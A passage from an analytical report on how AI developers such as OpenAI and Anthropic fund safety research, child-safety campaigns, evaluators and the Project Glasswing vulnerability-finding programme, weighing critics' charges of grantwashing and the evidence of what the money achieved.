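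The evidence for the charge of neglect is also mixed. The $2 million fits the charge well, since research on children's safety is popular and OpenAI can easily afford the sum. But $1 billion is a large sum, and faster virus detection is unlikely to win a company many customers. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action also counts against the charge, since it supports a campaign for safeguards that could slow Anthropic.

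The small sums for research on loss of control are more damaging. OpenAI's $7.5 million is tiny beside its cyberdefence pledge. The AI Safety Fund, whose backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, still had only "over $10 million" when it named new grantees two years after its launch, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund chose those grantees from more than 100 proposals, so a shortage of willing researchers is probably not the main reason it is so small.

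The OpenAI Foundation's priorities also give the charge some support. Its $130 million for AI resilience is less than 0.1% of its holdings, which were worth $167 billion at the end of 2025. By September the foundation had announced more than $225 million for medical research, including the $125 million described in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026). Curing diseases is popular but also very valuable, and new programmes often start slowly. Taylor wrote that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion across all its programmes within a year.

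Dividing risks by whether they come from outsiders or from the product itself fits OpenAI's figures better than dividing them into near-term and speculative. Hackers and terrorists are outsiders who misuse a model, whereas harm to vulnerable users and loss of control can come from the product. OpenAI's two grants for risks from the product add up to $9.5 million, less than 1% of the combined value of those grants and the cyberdefence pledge. Even if the cyberdefence help costs OpenAI only a tenth of its stated value, the share would be about 9%. One would expect this pattern from a company that avoids paying for evidence against itself, although OpenAI may just prefer to have its own staff fix its product.

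The unpublished sums could change this picture. If the SecureBio grant is part of the foundation's $130 million, about $113 million remains unexplained. If all of that went to model safety, the foundation would be giving 15 times as much as OpenAI's alignment grant, and the charge of neglect would look much weaker. If it all went to young people, the foundation would be giving more than 56 times OpenAI's pledge for children, and critics could hardly say it was ignoring present victims.

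## Case reports: grants and campaigns on children and mental health

OpenAI has more to fear from research on children and mental health than from most safety research, because a study could find that its product caused the harm. In August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections, while it faced a series of lawsuits over harm to young people, including deaths, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). In October the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compared these suits to claims that Meta had recently settled, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

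Between December 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI or the OpenAI Foundation funded four projects in this field. Anthropic helped fund one of them.

### OpenAI's mental health grants

On 1 December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health. In *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), the company said that people will increasingly use AI in personal areas of their lives, that the research is at an early stage across the industry, and that outside researchers can strengthen both its own safety work and the wider field.

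The for-profit company, not the foundation, paid for and ran the programme. OpenAI (2025) set each grant at between $5,000 and $100,000 and had a panel of "internal researchers and experts" choose the winners. It suggested nine topics, including slang that a chatbot's safeguards might miss, the right tone for teenagers, and support for grieving people. Research on most of the nine would help OpenAI improve ChatGPT. None was directly about how often chatbots make people's mental health worse, although applicants could propose their own topics.

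Later that month, two academics who study technology and human development called the programme grantwashing in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (Matias and Epps, 2025). They compared the grants with those of the US National Institute of Mental Health, whose median research project grant in 2024 was $642,918. OpenAI's largest grant would be less than a sixth of that, and its whole programme would pay for about three such projects. They also objected that OpenAI was withholding its records of how people use its products, which they said researchers needed most. They noted that OpenAI had announced the grants a week after its lawyers argued in court that it was not to blame for a California teenager's death.

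Matias and Epps argue that underfunding research can benefit a company whatever its intentions, because underfunded studies produce inconclusive results and doubt helps a company avoid liability. Researchers who accept the money may also lose credibility. In their own projects, Matias and Epps found that grieving families who blamed a technology company would not talk to scientists who took its money. Matias and Epps also cited a precedent from 2019, when Meta gave grants of $50,000 to six scientists who studied well-being on Instagram. According to a court ruling in Washington, Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing its own researchers to change their work to limit the company's liability.

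Whether $100,000 is too little depends on the research question. Suppose 1% of heavy chatbot users become seriously depressed within a year, compared with 0.5% of similar people who don't use chatbots. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group. Paying all 9,400 participants $20 each would cost $188,000, nearly twice OpenAI's largest grant, not including staff salaries.

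Small grants are more useful for other questions. For $50,000, a team could test whether ChatGPT recognises suicidal language in a regional dialect, or pilot a questionnaire for a later, larger study. Matias and Epps therefore overstate the problem when they write that such studies "inevitably produce inconclusive results". Their criticism applies best to the question at the centre of the lawsuits, whether the product causes serious harm, because such harm is rare enough to require a large study.

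Privacy is a good reason for OpenAI not to hand over transcripts of conversations about suicide, but it does not justify withholding statistics. These conversations are among the most private records a company holds, and a reader may recognise the writer even with the names removed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, notes that OpenAI has itself disclosed that more than a million users a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts (EPIC, 2026). If OpenAI can count those users, it can probably also report their age groups and how often its safeguards failed them. Researchers could also ask volunteers for their chat histories. Matias and Epps had asked for a scheme that protected privacy, so OpenAI could meet much of their demand for data without publishing anyone's conversations.

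OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications and had notified the winners by 28 January 2026. It could fund at most 400 projects with the smallest grants, or 20 with the largest. Its update did not name the winners or report any findings. Without a list of the funded projects, outsiders cannot check later whether some of them went unpublished. Oostrom's study of drug trials found that failure to publish was the main source of bias.

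In September 2026, OpenAI offered another $5 million, this time for research on AI and the development of teenagers aged 13 to 17. It raised the limit to $1 million per project (*Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development*, 2026), which largely answers the complaint about grant size. The topics were also closer to the disputed question, since they included how different patterns of use relate to teenagers' development. Applicants had to disclose conflicts of interest, and the criteria included a project's ability to produce trustworthy findings, whether or not they favoured AI companies.

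The other terms gave OpenAI more influence. It could prefer studies that involved ChatGPT, and it wanted projects to complement its internal research. Grantees had to send it an interim update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report. OpenAI strongly encouraged them to publish but did not require it. It would therefore learn of a damaging result before the public did, and a researcher who hoped for another grant could submit the private report and choose not to publish without breaking any rule. The grant offer did not include access to usage records.

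A smaller programme for Europe, the Middle East and Africa was worth €500,000. According to OpenAI's *EMEA Youth & Wellbeing Grant* (2026), the company's legal and communications staff had to approve each award. They may have checked only contracts and press releases, but the rule let people responsible for the company's image stop a grant.

OpenAI has committed about $9 million to this field, counting the mental health and teen development programmes and the $2 million it pledged in November. That is slightly more than the $7.5 million it gave for alignment research, and less than 1% of its pledge for cyberdefence.

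### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, co-sponsored a California bill to protect children from chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then both proposed ballot measures, which would let voters make the law directly.

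On 9 January 2026 they dropped their rival measures and backed a single one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) had written. It would have required AI companies to:

- estimate users' ages and give parents controls;
- stop advertising to children;
- prevent chatbots from making children emotionally dependent or simulating romance with them;
- submit to independent safety audits, with investigations and fines by the state's attorney general.

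OpenAI was unusually open about what it hoped to gain. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure* quotes Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, as saying that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that such trust was important for "the societal license to be able to operate". Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, cited polls showing overwhelming support for stronger protections and said he would use any route that put them into law.

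In March, other child-safety campaigners, including EPIC, asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. They objected that its protections were too narrow, that it would limit families' ability to sue, and that companies should not write the rules for harms they are accused of causing. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. State senator Steve Padilla, who had written an earlier chatbot law, objected that the measure would put its rules into the state constitution, where legislators would find them hard to update.

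The objection about authorship is the weakest, because Common Sense Media wrote the text and OpenAI would have had to accept audits and fines. The limit on lawsuits is more serious, because a lawsuit can compensate a family and force a company to hand over internal documents, while a fine goes to the state. If EPIC's reading of the measure is right, OpenAI could have saved far more on lawsuits than it spent on the campaign.

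Gizmodo, a technology news site, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the act. Gizmodo also noted that Sam Altman heads a company that provides age verification, which the act would have required, but offered no evidence that this affected the act's text.

After Common Sense Media met the measure's opponents in February, the measure's backers put it on hold and tried to negotiate a law with the legislature instead, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition supported this effort and in March asked child-safety groups to endorse a list of policy priorities. The San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI had "entirely funded" the coalition, but that the coalition's messages and website did not mention the company. Some groups said they had endorsed the priorities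 without knowing who funded the coalition. One nonprofit leader told the newspaper that the discovery left "a very grimy feeling", and at least two of the groups left the coalition.

Futurism went further and called the coalition a front group founded by lawyers working for OpenAI. Its article, Gizmodo's and Wikiwand's all draw on the Standard's reporting, so they should count as one investigation. OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises an NBC Bay Area story that described the company as joining the coalition, so its involvement was not a complete secret. But a group that heard OpenAI had joined the coalition would not guess that the company paid for all of it.

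The Standard called the priorities vague but fairly uncontroversial, so the groups may not have endorsed anything they disagreed with. The harm was that a lawmaker who sees a dozen children's charities behind a proposal will assume that each judged it independently. Bertrand and colleagues identified the same problem in comments on federal rules.

In September, Newsom signed a set of bills to protect children online, some of which limit chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) had written to the governor in strong support of a bill on the same subject, SB 1119, whose authors included Padilla and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Bauer-Kahan had written the bill that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed in 2025. OpenAI may have changed its mind or found that the new bill suited it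 better.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

In May 2026, Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products that children use and publishes the results. Common Sense Media (2026) named Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, the social media company Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and wealthy individuals as funders. It did not say how much each gave, so readers cannot tell whether the institute could afford to lose any one funder.

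On the institute's website, Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI* states that "some of our funders make AI products that we test". It adds that the institute alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations and has complete editorial independence over what it publishes. The institute's conflict rule bars current employees and affiliates of funders or partner organisations from its board of advisers. Former executives may serve, and one adviser, John Giannandrea, used to run AI work at Apple and Google. The rule does not limit how much of the budget funders may provide, and the institute's managers may still worry about losing the money.

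Common Sense Media and OpenAI had also become political partners four months earlier. The partnership could make criticism awkward even if no funder ever tried to influence a rating.

Before the institute launched, Common Sense Media had published assessments that identified risks to teenagers from ChatGPT and Claude, the main products of two future funders, and from Google's Gemini and Meta AI. That record is encouraging, but it cannot show how the institute treats its donors.

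A better check would compare ratings from before and after the launch, using Gemini and Meta AI as a control group because their makers are not among the listed funders. If the ratings of ChatGPT and Claude rose while the others stayed the same, either the institute had become more lenient or the two products had become safer. Outsiders could find out which by running the tests themselves once the institute makes them open-source, as it plans to do for developers. Open-source tests would also let developers train their models to pass, so the institute would need to keep some tests private until after the rating.

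The institute compares its work to crash-test ratings for cars. Insurers fund one of the main US crash-testing bodies, and they have reason to want strict tests because they lose money when people are hurt. An AI developer's interest is more mixed, because it benefits from both a safer product and a flattering score.

A developer can also gain before the institute rates anything. When OpenAI called for an international youth AI safety institute ahead of a G7 summit, it said it was already building on related work, including the institute that the OpenAI Foundation supports (Pulse 2.0, *OpenAI Calls For International Youth AI Safety Institute Ahead Of G7 Leaders’ Summit*). The company thus used the foundation's gift to support its own regulatory proposals.

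### The November 2026 pledge

OpenAI's November pledge of $2 million came with the clearest written protection for researchers. The money supports the scientific network of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI. Governments, UN agencies, technology companies and civil society groups launched the coalition in Geneva in July (UN News, *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age*, 2026).

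OpenAI also signed the coalition's charter at the Paris Peace Forum. The Élysée published it as *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), with a section on independent research and annexes on organising the research programme and communicating its results. OpenAI wrote that, under the charter, research teams keep control of their conclusions and the published findings will include negative and inconclusive ones. If the network keeps that promise, a company cannot withhold an unfavourable result, whereas it could under the terms of the September grants.

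The promise does more to protect the answers researchers reach than the choice of questions. OpenAI is funding measurement tools, and the choice of measure can decide how safe a product looks. For example, a chatbot that always refuses to discuss self-harm would do well on a test of refusals, even if lonely teenagers who used it saw less and less of their friends. Honest teams could use such a test, publish everything and still miss the more important harm.

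Much also depends on who chooses the teams, since technology companies belong to the coalition. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not named the teams, given a timetable or explained how the network would divide the money. A new programme may not have settled these details, so it is too early to treat their absence as suspicious.

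OpenAI could gain influence over legislation as well as improve its products. In the same announcement, it called for laws that protect young people while preserving their access to AI, and said it looked forward to working with European policymakers on the EU Kids Act. Policymakers are likely to be more receptive to a company that has just paid for independent research.

### Comparing the cases

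| | Money | Control of the work | Disclosure | What the developer could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health grants | Up to $2 million from OpenAI | OpenAI's panel chose the projects | Funder and terms public; winners not named in the January update | A safer product, a better reputation |
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | Sum unknown; $10 million pledged for the related ballot measure | Lawyers working for OpenAI reportedly founded it | Some supporters did not know OpenAI was paying | Rules it could accept, apparent public support |
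| Youth AI Safety Institute | Sums unpublished; Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among several funders | The institute | Funders named and the conflict acknowledged | Credibility, useful tests |
| November pledge | $2 million from OpenAI | Research teams control their conclusions | Funder public; division of the money unknown | A better reputation, influence on law |

Disclosure and independence do not always go together. Every applicant for a mental health grant knew that OpenAI was paying, yet the company still chose the projects. The coalition's priorities, by contrast, might have won the same endorsements if its emails had included a sentence naming the funder. The size of a gift also does not show how worrying it is. The September grants addressed the complaint about small sums, but the smaller November pledge better protected researchers from pressure to keep quiet.

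A single well-documented case can establish that a problem occurs and how it comes about. The coalition shows that AI developers do not always make their role clear when they pay for advocacy, but it cannot establish how often they hide it. Matias and Epps overlook this limit when they write that the grantwashing playbook "works every time", which a handful of examples cannot prove.

Reported cases can make concealment look more or less common than it is. Suppose that AI developers made 200 gifts and hid their role in 10 of them. If journalists wrote about eight of the hidden gifts, because they made better stories, and only four of the others, two-thirds of the published cases would involve concealment, although the true rate was 5%. But if the developers hid their role so well that journalists found only one of the ten, readers would underestimate the number of hidden gifts tenfold. The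 four cases in this section all involve OpenAI or its foundation, so they offer little guidance about Google or Meta. To estimate how often developers hide their role, researchers would have to draw gifts at random from a list that covers every large developer and is based on tax and lobbying records as well as company announcements.

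## What the grants and donated products have achieved

Recipients of AI safety grants use the money or credits to produce outputs, such as papers, tests and reports of software flaws. An output can reduce harm only if someone with the power to act adopts it, for example by patching a flaw or changing how a company trains its models. The outcome is any resulting reduction in harm, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

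Most funded projects don't end up reducing harm. Suppose a fund pays for 60 projects. Thirty produce something useful, six of those find a user, and three of those six reduce harm. The fund may still have been a good investment if those three matter enough, but nobody can tell that from the number of grants.

### Research grants

OpenAI launched its Superalignment Fast Grants in 2023 to support research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the programme offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could get $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. OpenAI's share may have been modest. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that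 at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation.

*Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (University of Oxford, 2024) reports on one group of winners and puts the programme's acceptance rate below 2%. There seems to be no public evaluation of what the programme as a whole produced.

The people at OpenAI best placed to use the results soon left. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in mid-2023 and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, after team leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed a second safety team that October, and in February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, which The Next Web describes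 as Superalignment's successor.

By the time Oxford announced its grant, the Superalignment team that had asked for the research had been gone for six months. Other OpenAI staff and rival companies could still have used the grantees' work. OpenAI's newer Safety Fellowship, which began in September 2026, has a similar weakness. Fellows must produce a paper, benchmark or dataset by February 2027, and they receive credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. Those terms don't commit OpenAI to using the fellows' work.

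OpenAI's other grant programme of 2023, Democratic Inputs to AI, had a clearer route to adoption. It gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. In January 2024, OpenAI published lessons from their work and said it would form a team to collect public input and build that input into its models. That is more follow-up than most grants get, but it doesn't show whether any users benefited.

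The AI Safety Fund's outputs are easier to identify. The Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies set up the fund with several charitable donors, and it has made two rounds of grants. In the second, in December 2025, 11 recipients shared more than $5 million, or about $450,000 each, according to the Forum. Most of their projects develop tests or monitoring tools. Two study how groups of AI systems interact, a subject that Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to neglect.

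The fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, now finished, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. SecureBio developed the test to find out whether a model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work with viruses. Anthropic, one of the fund's donors, used it in its 2025 safety assessment of Claude Opus 4. Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks improve simply because models become more capable, a problem that a test of dangerous knowledge avoids. But the test prevents harm only if a company responds to a worrying score by strengthening its safeguards.

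The Alignment Project is too new to have results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the fund and launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total. More than 800 applicants competed for the first 60 awards. Outside experts reviewed the shortlisted proposals, so OpenAI did not simply pick the projects it liked.

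The awards fund work well beyond what would help a company sell its current models. One went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that is trying to build an AI system that is safe by design. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would neglect this kind of work too. Company money reached it through the pooled fund, but it is unclear from the awards whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have funded it on their own.

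### Who received Glasswing's help

Project Glasswing has the fullest public record of any of these programmes because Anthropic publishes running totals and software flaws leave evidence that outsiders can check. It is also the largest test of whether a developer can reduce harm by giving away its own product.

In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, to join Project Glasswing (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026), Anthropic merged Glasswing with its scheme for vetted security professionals in October, creating three levels of access.

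Credits now make up even more of the gift. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). If this is in addition to the original $100 million, Anthropic has announced $135 million in credits and $4 million in cash, so less than 3% of the total is cash. The cash has at least given recipients some freedom. The Apache Software Foundation used its $1.5 million from Anthropic to start a programme on responsible AI that will run for at least three years and aims to raise $10 million.

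### How many flaws people fixed

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about the first month, according to Anthropic. Outsiders cannot see most of the fixes, because companies often patch their own products quietly. Mozilla is an exception. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

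Progress on open-source software has been slower. Anthropic itself used its models to scan more than 1,000 projects and reported the flaws it found to their maintainers, many of them volunteers. As of 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, or 6% (Openwall, 2026). By early November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629, or 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026).

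Critics have publicised a count of 217 fixes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That count is too low because it covers only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public register. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the register with Anthropic's dashboard, which also counts patches that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic. VulnCheck wrote that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November, but the dashboard total rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity (2026) had quoted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

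The higher figure may give Anthropic too much credit, because Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Both sides of the dispute have commercial interests, since VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted scanning project. That project checks every finding before reporting it, and Cornelißen says maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. The comparison involved only 15 projects, so it is not a fair trial, but it suggests that a slower programme can waste less of the maintainers' time.

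Anthropic's accuracy figure also calls for caution. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the possible flaws that outside firms checked were real, but those firms had checked only 6,376 of 37,966. The percentage also counts as real both duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. Claude's severity ratings look inflated too. Where the register gave ratings from both Claude and maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

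False alarms take up maintainers' time, because they have to investigate each one. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had analysed 34 reports from Anthropic by early November. Poireault reports that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Stenberg had yet to judge the other nine. Curl is an unusually hard test because many people and programs had already searched it for flaws, so other projects may have gained more.

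A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. Anthropic has reported one case in which Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which is the closest thing to a documented outcome. No one has published an estimate of how many attacks the project has prevented.

### The charge that it was marketing

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move". He wrote that reporters had uncritically repeated an untrue claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding details. At the launch, Marcus had quoted a similar doubt in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, from a sceptic who suspected the claims were "overhyped" because outsiders could not evaluate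 the model.

Anthropic had a sound reason to withhold some details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but that does not excuse the mismatch between the totals in its own dashboard and register. Outsiders also tested the model. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found it a step up from earlier models, with a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

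The most useful review of the evidence is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to break into a system. Anthropic had advertised the two abilities together.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one score for exploitation and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic's claim of a leap in this ability was therefore justified.

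The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but Glasswing had greatly increased what people spent on searching. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month and finds 10 flaws, then gets a new model, spends $100,000 a month and finds 40. It finds four times as many flaws, but each one costs $2,500 to find instead of $1,000. No one had published a fair comparison, which would give the old and new models the same budget.

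Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. Later evidence weakens both points: Stenberg's results and the gap between Claude's severity ratings and the maintainers'. But the curl reports were a hard case, and maintainers may have their own reasons to rate a flaw as minor.

Glasswing did promote Anthropic's products. The update that reported its first results also advertised Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers. When Anthropic announced free credits in August, it also introduced a stronger version of the tool, billed at normal rates. But the project also led to real repairs, which suggests it was more than publicity. Schneier's objection is strongest as a warning about the evidence, because most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which benefits from the publicity.

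### What credits cost the giver

Suppose a developer gives away $100 million in credits, valued at list price, and running the model costs it 40% of that price. If recipients use all the credits, the gift costs the developer $40 million. If they then buy $50 million of use that they would not otherwise have bought, the developer makes a $30 million profit on those sales, and the net cost of the gift falls to $10 million. The profit on about $67 million of such sales would cover the full cost of the gift.

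The cost could be lower still if recipients leave credits unused. Anthropic promised "up to" $100 million, and if recipients in the example used only half, the cost would be $20 million before counting any later sales. The cost could also be much higher if the developer is short of computing power, because it would then have to turn away paying customers to serve free ones, losing a dollar of revenue for each dollar of credits used.

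A gift that costs the giver $10 million may be worth more than $100 million to the recipients. A water company that uses $1,000 in credits to find a flaw could avoid an attack that would have cost it millions. Early access was also valuable because Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general sale.

But credits are worth less than their list price to open-source maintainers, who mostly lack time. By November, Anthropic had found about 31,600 possible flaws that no outside reviewer had checked. If each check took four hours, one person would need about 70 years to clear the backlog. At $200,000 a year, the checks alone would cost $14 million, three and a half times Glasswing's cash donations. Credits can help with checking and patching, and the August fund is meant partly for writing patches, but a person still has to decide whether each patch is safe to use.

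Cash can pay that person. In March, Anthropic, OpenAI and five other donors gave $12.5 million through the Linux Foundation, partly to help maintainers sort through the large number of reports. That was about three times Glasswing's cash donations.

OpenAI's $1 billion cyberdefence pledge is closer in form to Glasswing because it also includes the donor's own tools. Its stated value is more than seven times the total of Glasswing's credits, but at the start of December it was less than three months old, too recent to judge by results. If OpenAI publishes how many flaws recipients find and fix, outsiders will be able to compare the two programmes on that measure, which is better than list price.

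The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund gives community groups unrestricted grants and lets them choose any company's tools or none. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a first round of $40.5 million for 208 groups in December 2025, followed by another $9.5 million. More than 3,000 nonprofits had applied, and outside advisers reviewed the applications before the board made the final decisions, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. The grants announced in October 2026 averaged about $307,000.

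A $50 million programme of unrestricted grants costs the giver $50 million, and a group can use the money to hire a translator if it needs one more than a chatbot. But the results are harder to trace, because the money can pay for anything a group does. The OpenAI Foundation highlights one recipient that used AI to help rural schools triple the number of students receiving mental health services. The foundation reported this result when it announced the grant, so the new money cannot have caused it.

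### What would have happened anyway

The table shows how far along the chain each programme's public record goes.

| Programme | Output | Adoption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | Research grants, with no full public account of results | Unclear | No data |
| Democratic Inputs to AI | Ten experiments in public consultation | OpenAI said it would form a team to build on them | No data |
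| AI Safety Fund | Tests and monitoring tools | Anthropic used the virology test | No data |
| Alignment Project | 60 projects under way | Too early | Too early |
| Project Glasswing | 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, plus partners' findings | At least 629 open-source patches and 271 in Firefox | One reported fraud prevented |
| People-First AI Fund | Grants to 208 groups in the first round and 163 in the latest | Recipients choose their own tools | No measured effect of the grants |

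Much of the alignment research would probably have found other support. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended $15.7 million for similar work, more than the whole Fast Grants programme. One of its recipients, the Stanford scientist Surya Ganguli, also leads a project that won money from the Alignment Project. The Alignment Project had more than £15 million before OpenAI joined, and its backers include governments and charities, so a smaller version would probably have existed without company money.

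Company money can add research when there are more good proposals than grants. The Fast Grants programme rejected more than 98% of applicants, and the Alignment Project rejected more than 90%. Unless most of the rejected proposals were poor, the extra money probably paid for work that would otherwise have waited or never begun. Without the companies, the projects most likely to have lost funding are those near the cut-off, because any funder would have chosen the best-known ones first.

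How much difference Glasswing made depends on the recipient. Apple, Google and Microsoft could have paid for the searches themselves and had strong reasons to do so, but volunteers who maintain free software could not have paid. Not every search needed Mythos, either. Anthropic says business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributed their speed largely to their fixing their own code.

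Other people would have found many of these flaws later. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that separate searches increasingly turn up the same flaw. The company will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, starting with reports made in January 2027. The number of duplicates in its register rose from 2 in September to more than 1,650 in November, though some may be repeats from its own scans.

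If flaws are so easy to rediscover, then Glasswing mostly gave defenders time. A few months' lead is of little use unless maintainers read the report and release a patch before an attacker finds the same flaw. By mid-November, some of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported more than 90 days earlier were still not public, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days.

The benefit looks smaller when compared with a world in which Anthropic had never built Mythos, because defenders would then have had less need of a head start. Anthropic's answer, in its June announcement, was that many other companies would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. If that forecast was right, the danger was coming anyway, and early warning helped. But competition from Anthropic may be part of the reason its rivals move so fast, in which case some of the benefit comes from fixing a problem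 that the company helped to create.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. But the number would also be low if the work had succeeded, since the aim was to fix flaws before anyone used them. Attack records could eventually help researchers decide between these explanations, if they compare attacks on projects that Anthropic scanned early with attacks on similar projects that it scanned later or not at all.

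## Foundations and evaluators that depend on AI wealth

A charity that holds shares in an AI company can lose money by doing its job, because research that exposes a danger in the company's product may lower the value of the shares.

Suppose a charity owns $100 billion of shares in a developer and wants to reduce the risks of AI. For $10 million, it could fund a study with an even chance of showing that the developer's next model is unsafe. If it does, the developer will postpone the model and its shares will fall by 10%. The charity's expected loss on its shares is $5 billion, 500 times the price of the study. A charity that had sold its shares and invested the money elsewhere would lose only the $10 million.

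The study could still be worth funding. If postponing the model would prevent $50 billion of harm to the public, the expected benefit is $25 billion. But the directors would see the share price fall within days and might never see the harm they had prevented.

### The OpenAI Foundation's money

The OpenAI Foundation faces this problem on a very large scale. At the end of 2025 it held $167 billion: about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to the New York Times report that Slashdot quotes. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would reduce the equity by about $1.4 billion. The foundation approved less than that, $1 billion, in grants over eight months of 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. It had paid out several hundred million dollars of that $1 billion.

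In 2025, the foundation gave only about $41 million, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. This comparison is unfair because the foundation began the year with about $14 million and gained its huge stake through a restructuring in October. Nearly all of the $41 million was probably the first round of the People-First AI Fund, which went to community groups. The 2025 figures are therefore very weak evidence of how the foundation treats safety research.

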